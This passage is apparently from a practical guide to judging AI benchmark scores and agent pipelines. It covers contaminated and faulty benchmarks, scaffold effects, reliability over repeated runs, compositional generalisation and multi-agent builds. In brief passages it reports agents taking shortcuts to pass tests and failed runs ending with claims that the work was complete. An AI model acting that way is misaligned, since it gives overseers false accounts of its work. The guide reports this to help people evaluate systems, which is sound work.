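If a model saw the questions and answers in training, its score partly measures memory. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard test of programming. It gives a model a bug report and the code of a public project, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the reference fixes. Gemini 3 Flash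 did so when given only a task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version.

The best protection against memorized answers is to test on recent or private examples, such as a firm's own jobs from last month. OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity when it built a new version of ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to performance on next month's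 flaws.

### Faulty marking

Tests can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so correct fixes that used another name failed. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied on skill alone would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

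OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space, while the hidden test accepted only two. Other tests let incomplete work pass. The top pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

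Experts also make mistakes when they write test problems and solutions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's physics answers wrong before finding that the errors were in the specialists' solutions. As models improve, errors in the tests will cause a growing share of their apparent failures, so it is worth checking the questions that nearly every model fails. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes how researchers used statistics to find such questions in nine benchmarks and a language model to screen them. Of the questions they flagged, 84% had real flaws.

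Epoch AI now reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported that one benchmark had passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information for a verdict. Buyers should therefore look for an independent audit before relying on a published score.

### Special scaffolds and unequal budgets

A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed even more. On OSWorld 2.0, most of the official baseline agents work only through the screen, by clicking and typing, but the scaffold in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the agent run commands directly. Running commands is a sensible way to get work done,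 but comparing models is unfair when only some of them can do it.

Even the company that hosts a model can affect its test score, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. These problems matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, matched independent runs.

Tests also need to account for budget. OpenAI's published scores for Astra are the maximum at any level of effort, so a customer on a cheaper setting may get worse results. In the June tests on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the jobs at about $72 per attempt, and GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% at about $25. Dividing cost by success rate gives roughly $350 per finished job for Opus and $200 for GPT-5.5, so the model with the higher score cost more per finished job, at least for the jobs that both could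 do.

### One success in five, or five out of five

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, so a developer who counts the best of five tries can report a score of almost 100%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so an office that runs the task once every weekday gets through only about one week in three without an error.

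"At least once" is the right measure if a quick, reliable check can identify a correct result. A programmer with reliable tests can rerun the model until its code passes, which takes 1.25 tries on average at an 80% success rate. Without such a check, the user has five answers and doesn't know which to trust. The majority answer would be right about 94% of the time here, but only if the errors are independent. If the model misreads the instruction the same way every time, all five answers will be wrong.

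Repeated runs also show what an average conceals. Two models can both average 80% on a set of tasks for different reasons:

| | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks, never at the rest | 80% | 80% |

The second model is much easier to use, because the firm can learn which tasks not to give it. Real systems fall in between. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, but only four were the same in both. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. So it could do most of the tasks it failed the first time, but not reliably.

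Showing that a system is reliable takes many runs. If it succeeds 20 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 14%. Getting that bound down to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. The runs also have to cover the variety of real inputs, because 300 successes on the same invoice are little evidence that the system can handle one from another supplier.

### What a high score allows

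A high score on a sound test is a good reason to hand over the task, as long as the inputs have the same form as in the test. Putting them in that form often takes work. One contributor to TheoPhysEval asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. To make the answer checkable, the organisers added a formula for the material's response and values for the particle's mass, its speed and several other quantities. Even after such preparation, two of the 50 prompts left a convention unspecified, so markers had to accept more than one answer.

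In research, most of the work comes before such a prompt exists. Someone has to choose a theory, find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. If the calculation is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this, but they have no measurements to support that impression.

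The same division applies to the bicycle maker's market report. If a system computes growth rates correctly from 300 clean tables, the analyst can stop doing that calculation. But the test doesn't show whether the system would notice when one source counts shipments and another counts retail sales, because whoever prepared the tables had already resolved such differences.

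## Test whether a model can combine known skills on unfamiliar problems

An analyst's work calls for skills in combinations that nobody listed in advance. No test can cover them all, since 100 skills make 9,900 ordered pairs and almost a million ordered triples. It therefore matters whether a model that can do A and B separately can also do A and then B in a form it has never seen. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. A system that has it needs to learn only the 100 skills, without also practising their combinations.

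### Measure the parts, then the combination

Suppose the bicycle maker sold 27,000 bicycles to German riders last year and wants to know its market share. Across the whole market, factories shipped 300,000 bicycles to shops, and the shops' stock rose from 40,000 to 70,000. The answer takes two steps:

- **Part A:** the shops sold 40,000 + 300,000 − 70,000 = 270,000 bicycles to riders.
- **Part B:** the maker's share is 27,000 ÷ 270,000 = 10%.

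A model that skips part A divides by shipments and gets 9%, so its wrong answer shows which step is missing.

To test the combination, the firm writes 100 cases with different numbers. It asks the model for part A alone, for part B alone with the sales figure supplied, and for the whole answer, each in a fresh session. The compositionality gap is the share of whole questions that the model gets wrong among those where it got both parts right. This measure leaves out the other cases because a model that can't do part A will fail the whole question whether or not it can combine the parts.

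Correcting for stock and then working out a share is a standard exercise, however, and the model may have learned the pair as one routine. The firm therefore needs another 100 cases with a rule of its own, such as counting each cargo bicycle as two ordinary ones. It has to retest the parts in this new form, since an odd rule may make them harder too. Here are some invented results:

| | Both parts right | Whole question also right | Gap |
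|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook form | 95 of 100 | 92 of 95 | 3% |
| The firm's own form | 90 of 100 | 63 of 90 | 30% |

This model has learned one combination but is poor at making new ones. A single score of 63% on the firm's questions would not have shown this, because a model that couldn't do part A might have scored the same.

Random mistakes can also make a model look worse at combining skills than it is. If a model gets each part wrong 5% of the time, it will fail about 10% of two-part problems (1 − 0.95²) even if it combines the parts perfectly. Testing each part several times gives an estimate of this expected failure rate, and only failures above it count against the model's ability to combine. A few analysts should answer the same questions, since unclear wording may cause some of the remaining failures.

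### Two-step questions and long multiplication

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues generated thousands of questions that joined two facts unlikely to appear together in any text, such as the telephone calling code of the country where a certain celebrity was born. GPT-3 often answered both parts correctly when asked each one separately, but it still failed about 40% of the combined questions in those cases. They called this failure rate the compositionality gap. Larger versions of GPT-3 recalled more facts, but their gap was about the same, so recalling more facts did not make the model better at combining them.

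Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested longer chains of steps in *Faith and Fate* (2023). Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. GPT-4 got 59% of these problems right when it answered directly. With four-digit numbers, which take sixteen products, it got 4% right.

A constant error rate at each step can't explain such a steep fall. If GPT-4 had the same chance of error at every step, 59% over nine steps would mean about 94% per step, and sixteen steps would still give about 39%. Dziri and colleagues proposed that models piece together fragments of calculations memorised from training, without learning the general procedure. On this account, models do worse on larger products because these contain more unfamiliar fragments. They also found that correct answers tended to be those whose intermediate steps had appeared in the training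 data. When they trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it did almost perfectly on new problems of the same size and failed on bigger ones. A model can get some digits right without multiplying properly, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Writing out the reasoning narrowed the gap on two-step questions. Press and colleagues had the model write a follow-up question ("Where was this person born?"), answer it, and then give the final answer. A model that answers at once has to find the birthplace and use it within a single pass through its network. Once the model has written down the birthplace, it has only a one-step question left to answer.

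Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on multiplications with every step written out, but it still failed on numbers longer than those in its training. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has favoured solutions in which the model checks its work and tries another approach. They have also given models tools for running code. A model with such a tool can multiply exactly by writing a one-line program, so long multiplication is now a poor test of whether it can combine steps. Testers need problems that combine skills in ways no ready-made program covers.

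### The ARC puzzles

The unfamiliar puzzles in Chollet's ARC-AGI series combine skills that small children have, such as recognising an object, counting, and seeing symmetry. In the first two versions, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), there are usually three to five example pairs, and the grids have at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right.

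**ARC-AGI-1** (2019) consists mostly of puzzles that take one or two steps to solve. In one, red lines act as mirrors, and the solver has to draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around them. Programs could solve many of these puzzles by searching through short sequences of standard operations.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses longer chains of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and rules that change with the context. For example, a solver might have to rotate shapes with a blue border, reflect shapes with a green border, and then stack the results by size. Each operation is familiar, but a solver who applies them in the wrong order gets no credit.

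**ARC-AGI-3** replaces the example pairs with small turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human game designers made each one, and the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with human players.

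| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96% | 84.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 74.0% | 23.5% | – |
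| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The February scores come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was fast. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the top commercial model scored 37.6%, and that a system that repeatedly revised its own solutions scored 54%.

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best system scored about 13% on a preview of ARC-AGI-3, while people remained close to perfect on all three versions. They concluded that AI had "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization".

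That comparison overstates how well people do. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people tried each one. The average individual scored 60%, according to the survey, so Gemini 3 Deep Think had already passed a typical person. The drop between versions also differs from the gap that Press and colleagues measured, because ARC's scores don't include separate tests of each operation. ARC-AGI-3 adds exploration and memory, so a low score there can have several causes.

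The strongest models now score almost as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-6.2 loses less than three points. Cheaper and smaller models such as Haiku 5.5 and Beam 1.0 still lose a great deal, even though Haiku scores 89% on the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A firm that tests combinations of skills on a leading model and then switches to a cheaper one should run the test again.

The new puzzles use a familiar format. The winners of the 2025 competition trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning still depends on knowledge. A high score is good evidence that a system can combine grid operations in new ways, but weaker evidence that it can combine the rules of bicycle accounting, because nobody has generated practice puzzles for them.

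### How much the scaffold contributed

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when linking to OpenAI's announcement. ARC Prize's standard scaffold doesn't preserve it.

OpenAI had found the effect about five weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the history when it grew too long (a process called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to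 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize tested Astra with both scaffolds at several levels of reasoning effort on games that it keeps partly private:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Scaffold that keeps reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
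| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, Astra's score depends heavily on its reasoning effort at each move. When it can keep its earlier reasoning, effort hardly affects the score, and every run costs less. Much of the extra effort in the standard runs probably repeated work Astra had already done.

The newer model raised the score more than the better scaffold did. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra under the standard scaffold added 55 points, and switching to the better scaffold then added 37. The same scaffold change had added only 25 points for Sol, though on a different set of games. The scaffold's settings don't include what a game's objects do or how to win, so Astra still had to work out the rules and combine them by itself.

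ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It now publishes both scores. The higher score is more relevant for judging whether a model can combine skills, because human players can remember their plans between moves. Buyers need the score from the scaffold they will use. The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. For example, ARC Prize's list puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, by 100% to 97.7%, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard scaffold.

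A third scaffold let Astra write and run programs, which shows more directly how it combined skills. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. After it learned how fighting worked, it wrote a second program that added combat, and later a third that predicted where patrols would be. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code or even a notepad, so these runs measure Astra and its tools together.

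A good scaffold can also help a weaker model score well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model without internet access. For each game, agents tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics card, and a version for ARC-AGI-2 scored 87.22%. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, though some submissions used a model already improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

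ARC-AGI-3 has little room left to separate the best models. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Inventing ideas is a different ability from recombining skills. ARC Prize had already said that its games' fixed rules and definite goals leave out much of the real world's complexity.

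### Slay the Spire as a check on familiarity

Commercial games can also test whether a model is combining skills or remembering. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game released nearly a decade ago, the player fights a series of monsters with a deck of cards and chooses new cards along the way. A card that is weak alone may be excellent with another, and an early choice can decide the game an hour later. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's test, in which a model plays by clicking on the screen. Within about six months, the best models went from winning almost no games to winning more than 90% at the easiest setting.

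Models have read a great deal about the game, so Epoch AI also tested them on its 2026 sequel, which they know less well. Mantell and Stewart give the results at the hardest settings, and the makers of two narrow engines have reported scores of their own:

| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Narrow engine | 90% (one character) | about 80% |
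| Top human players | about 85% | about 95% |

Astra wins more often at the sequel, the less familiar game, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Human scores give some idea of how much easier. Astra's win rate rises from a fifth of the top players' rate in the original to more than a third in the sequel, which suggests that unfamiliarity did it no harm. But the top players' odds of winning rise 3.4-fold from the original to the sequel, while Astra's rise 2.6-fold, so Astra may have lost something by knowing the sequel less well. The comparison therefore rules out the idea that Astra's skill is mostly memory, but can't rule out a modest contribution from memory.

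Much of what a player learns from the famous original game also carries over to the sequel. An obscure game would be a stricter control, so Epoch AI built a separate test on the board game Earthborne Rangers.

Astra is still far behind the top players at the hardest settings, and that gap is a better guide to what it still can't do than the ARC scores. Astra can learn what each card does and build a deck that wins 98% of games at the original's easiest setting. At the hardest setting, small errors of judgement across hundreds of linked choices are enough to lose. However, the test doesn't show whether Astra combines skills poorly, plans poorly or misreads the screen, and no one has measured it on each skill separately.

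The two narrow engines play well through practice rather than general skill. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that began with almost no knowledge of the original *Slay the Spire* and played about 13.8 million games against a simulator over a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games with one of the characters, examining up to 262,000 positions before each move. *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that AlphaDefect, a system trained by reinforcement learning, wins about 80% of games in the sequel at a very hard setting. The conditions differ from Epoch AI's because Amber Eye receives the game state directly, while Astra has to read the screen.

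Amber Eye's method needs a fast simulator and an undisputed winner, and applying it to a different game would mean building a new simulator and training again. Few office jobs have either. In those that do, such as routing deliveries or scheduling a factory, a narrow tool may well beat the best general model. No simulator exists for a market report with this year's unusual mixture of sources and rules, so the firm has to rely on a system that can combine skills it already has.

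## Test whether stages that work alone still work when joined

A system can pass a test of every stage of the bicycle maker's report and still deliver a bad report, because in the full job a stage may receive input that is wrong or in an unexpected form. To find out whether this matters, and where, the firm can test the pipeline in this order:

1. Write down what each stage must hand on (file format, units, definitions) and what counts as a pass.
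2. Test each stage alone, on inputs that a person has prepared and checked.
3. Run the whole job several times from the client's question, and keep every intermediate file.
4. In the runs that fail, replace one intermediate file with a correct one and rerun only the stages after it.
5. Repeat with the replacement at other points.

Suppose 20 reports fail. Four of them succeed when rerun from correct raw data, 15 when rerun from a correct clean table, and 16 when rerun from a correct analysis. Most of the failures then come from the cleaning stage, since correcting its output fixes 11 more reports than correcting its input. The firm should also rerun the same 20 without replacing anything, because a few will succeed by luck.

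### The product rule

Suppose each of the five stages succeeds on 90% of reports, failures at different stages are independent, and nobody corrects them. Out of 100 reports, 90 would get through the search for data, 81 through cleaning, and about 73 through analysis, 66 through charting and 59 through writing. The overall success rate is the product of the stage rates, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Each stage would need to succeed about 98% of the time for the overall rate to reach 90%.

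Independence is a strong assumption. If the same difficult reports defeat every stage, the whole can succeed 90% of the time. If each stage fails on different reports, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, write the rule without this assumption for a three-stage pipeline that looks for security flaws in code:

P(all succeed) = P(1 succeeds) × P(2 succeeds, given 1) × P(3 succeeds, given 1 and 2)

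A test with specially prepared inputs doesn't measure how often a later stage succeeds on the actual output of earlier stages. For example, an earlier stage may produce a correct table with column names that the next script can't read.

What the client receives also depends on whether anything catches the errors. Here are the results for the same five stages, with independent errors:

| What happens to an error | Right reports | Wrong reports delivered | Jobs stopped |
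|---|---|---|---|
| It passes unnoticed | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| A checker after each stage catches half of that stage's errors and stops the job | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| The same checker catches half, and someone corrects them | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Each later stage repairs half of the faulty inputs it receives | 82% | 18% | 0% |

A checker that only stops the job doesn't increase the number of correct reports, but it cuts the number of wrong ones delivered by more than half. If later stages can repair errors, the success rate levels off at about 82% no matter how many stages are added. Without repair, ten stages would succeed only 35% of the time. All these figures assume that the checker misses errors at random, but one that looks only for missing values and duplicates will always miss a table that mixes shipments with retail sales.

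Real pipelines recover from some errors. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) examined systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. At least one stage went wrong in 551 runs, but 202 of these (37%) still ended in a correct answer. When the answer was wrong, the error began before the writing stage in 71% of cases. Testing only final answers therefore misses many faults, and a firm that responds to wrong answers by improving the writing stage will usually be working on the wrong stage.

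Whether a later stage can repair an error depends largely on what information it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split arithmetic word problems into four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. They then put a wrong number into the first stage's output. In tests with the small open model Qwen3-14B, the error cut accuracy from 57% to 21% when each stage received only the previous stage's output. Accuracy with the error was 53% when the second stage also received the original problem, and 60% when all three later stages did.

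Splitting the work usually lowered accuracy even without the inserted error. The same model got 83% right when it answered in a single call, and three of the four models tested did worse with the four-stage pipeline than with a single call. Bu and colleagues used small models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models may lose less. Still, giving every stage the client's original question takes little effort. In the bicycle report, the later stages also need the sources' definitions, because nobody can tell from the question alone that one table counts shipments.

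### A neuroscience pipeline, alone and joined

In June 2026, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, applied this kind of test to real research. Biologists use light to switch particular nerve cells in fruit flies on or off, film the flies and measure how their behaviour changes. The analysis has seven stages:

- Body tracking follows each fly through the video.
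- Registration puts the paths into common coordinates.
- Feature computation turns the paths into measures of behaviour from given equations.
- Walking classification marks the frames in which a fly walks forward.
- Keypoint tracking finds 21 points on each fly's body.
- Gait segmentation divides each leg's movement into time on the ground and time in the air.
- Statistical comparison tests whether the light changed how long the legs stay on the ground, for ten genetic lines of fly.

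Most of these programs take a scientist days or months to write. The agents typically developed their code using three of the 44 videos, and the code then had to work on all 44. A stage passed if its output was about as good as the scientists' own, within a tolerance set for each task.

Four set-ups attempted each stage alone three times: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and a scaffold called Terminus-2 with each of the two models. Claude Code and Codex also attempted the whole pipeline under two prompts, again three times each. The minimal prompt supplied the raw data and the scientific goal, and the maximal prompt added the full instructions for every stage.

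| Stage | Alone, all four set-ups | Full run, Claude Code | Full run, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | No passes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Registration | Reliable except for Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Feature computation | Nearly all passed | 0 of 3* | 1 of 3* |
| Walking classification | Nearly all passed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Keypoint tracking | Reliable except for Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
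| Gait segmentation | Only Terminus-2 with Opus 4.6 had any passes | 0 of 3* | 0 of 3* |
| Statistical comparison | Both Opus 4.6 set-ups solved it | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The full runs in the table used the maximal prompt. An asterisk marks stages that Horstmann and colleagues could score only after inserting correct body tracking. Under the minimal prompt, the statistical comparison also failed in all six runs.

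Body tracking never worked, but that alone doesn't explain why the final comparison failed. It still failed every time when Horstmann and colleagues inserted correct tracking data into the finished pipelines. When they gave the last stage correct results from all the earlier stages, it passed in two of Claude Code's three runs and one of Codex's three. Codex then scored about the same as when the stage was tested alone, so the earlier stages explain its failure. Claude Code stayed below its perfect score from testing the stage alone, which suggests that it had also written a worse final stage in the full pipeline. With three runs per set-up, these results are only rough indications.

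The product rule explains only part of the decline. Horstmann and colleagues scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification separately from the earlier stages' output, so inherited errors can't account for the lower pass rates in these three stages. The agents did the same work less carefully when it was part of a bigger job. Claude Code trained its keypoint networks for fewer rounds, and Codex didn't vary the training images, a standard step it had included every time it did the stage alone. Multiplying the single-stage scores would therefore have given too optimistic a forecast even if the errors had been independent.

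Agents did best where they had labelled data and a score to improve, but in body tracking they had neither. They often looked at pictures of their results but failed to see or correct obvious faults. In four of eight trials with repeated attempts, they submitted something worse than their first version.

### Later models on long jobs

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are several versions behind the models now on sale. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on 97 scientific jobs that each required a set of consistent reports, tables, figures or code. The highest average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no system fully completed more than 20 jobs (20.6%). By the product rule, a system that met each of a dozen independent requirements 88% of the time would complete about 22% of jobs, which is a similar gap. In Claude Code, 75.5% of failed runs ended with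 a claim that the work was complete.

GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble with *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce published research. It averaged 59% of the available marks but got above 90% on only 13 of 93 papers. Across the systems tested, scores averaged about 62% each for building and running the models, and 43% for validating the results.

Current systems can already complete some other long jobs. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 jobs in a set that used fluid-simulation software and Astra passed 12, though a pass did not prove that every reported value came from the simulation. Because results vary, a firm can't infer from a model's age or general reputation whether its own pipeline will work. Whole-job scores also don't show whether a failure came from a stage or from a join between stages, so the firm still needs to insert correct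 results at different points to find the fault.

### How agents combine tools and other agents

An agent usually chooses a tool from a short description of its function and inputs, and can choose badly even when every tool works. In the neuroscience study, GPT-5.4 agents installed extra software packages in only about a quarter of trials, while Opus agents did so in 70%. One agent abandoned a standard image-processing library and wrote its own, which performed worse.

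Small results can go straight into the model's context. Large ones would crowd out the instructions, so the agent saves them in a file and passes on the file's name. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had the test programs print only a few lines and save the details to a log. The log put each error and its cause on one line so that an agent could find them with a text search.

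On a long job, the context fills up even if each result is short. The scaffold can then summarise the history, or a new session can start from written notes. In Carlini's project, each agent began every session with an empty context and read files that recorded progress, failed approaches and remaining tasks. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another.

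Another solution is to divide the context among agents. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the coding company Cursor does this. Planner agents split a goal into narrow pieces and delegate them but never write code. Each worker agent sees only its own piece. Lin thinks that teams benefit more from keeping each agent's context small than from working in parallel. Splitting the roles can also save money. A whole project cost $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, compared with $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, for similar quality.

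Models can now manage such teams themselves. In Latent Space's trial of GPT-6 Astra, one main agent often ran 20 to 50 others, watched their progress, and started and stopped them in waves.

Letting agents share discoveries can help more than adding agents. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without assigned roles exchange notes in a shared folder. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately. Four agents also shrank an image classifier to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best human entry. However, separate attempts could do better when computing was scarce or progress had no clear measure, so the result weakly supports giving a market report to a large team.

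### Large builds in 2026

Teams of agents have also produced very large pieces of work. Cursor ran hundreds of workers for almost a week, and they wrote more than a million lines of code trying to build a web browser from scratch. Lin later called the browser a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Lopopolo, in *Harness engineering*, describes a software product of about a million lines that a team at OpenAI shipped to its first users over five months. The team steered the agents throughout and wrote no code by hand. Agent teams later produced two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced the first in September, and Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported repeating it with less guidance in November.

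| Build | Agents and time | Result | What people supplied | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 agents, two weeks | 100,000 lines; can compile the Linux kernel | Outline of the design, tests, automatic restarts, an existing compiler for comparison | Carlini |
| Copy of the SQLite database | Planners and workers, graded at four hours | 73–85% of hidden tests at four hours, all of them later | 835 pages of documentation, a scaffold and a new version-control system | Lin |
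| Fermat proof | Dozens of agents, 11 days | 13 million lines | A platform that tracked which statements to prove next, occasional instructions on priorities | Anthropic |
| Fermat proof repeated | 1,000 agents, 28.7 hours | One-seventh as long | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, 19 reminders of the time left | Martin |

All four accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools. They are still strong evidence that teams of agents can do work far too large for one context window, provided someone has specified the result and supplied a way to check it.

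The Fermat proof, which uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, shows why checks matter. If agents had proved each theorem correctly 99.9% of the time without checks, the chance that all were right would have been less than one in a trillion. The proof succeeded because the agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they could retry each piece until it passed. Lean also checks that the pieces fit together, because each theorem must match exactly what later proofs require of it. The first attempts still failed when agents lost track of the project's state, and work resumed only after Anthropic moved them to a platform with a shared map of the theorems. The November team succeeded with a shared database instead of that platform, but it started with pieces of the earlier proof.

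Most business software has weaker checks than Lean, and those checks can be faulty. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system and compiler that AI wrote, records 12 defects in the test programs. Some tests could not fail, so the agent trusted meaningless results. Agents can also take shortcuts to pass tests, so Lin hid the SQLite tests from them and had people inspect the code for shortcuts afterwards.

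Carlini's compiler project found faults by inserting correct results. When all 16 agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini therefore had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, switching some of those files to GCC narrowed the search. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and testing files individually could not have found those faults.

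The compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code.

### Signs of a failure at a join

Mismatched formats are the easiest sign to spot. In the neuroscience study's full runs, nearly half of the keypoint and walking models did not fit the interface specified in the prompt, so nobody could score them. The agents made no basic formatting errors when they did one stage at a time. In the bicycle report, a similar error might be a column of dates that the charting program reads as text, or sales in thousands that the next stage treats as single bicycles. A short program can check column names, units and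 totals at each join.

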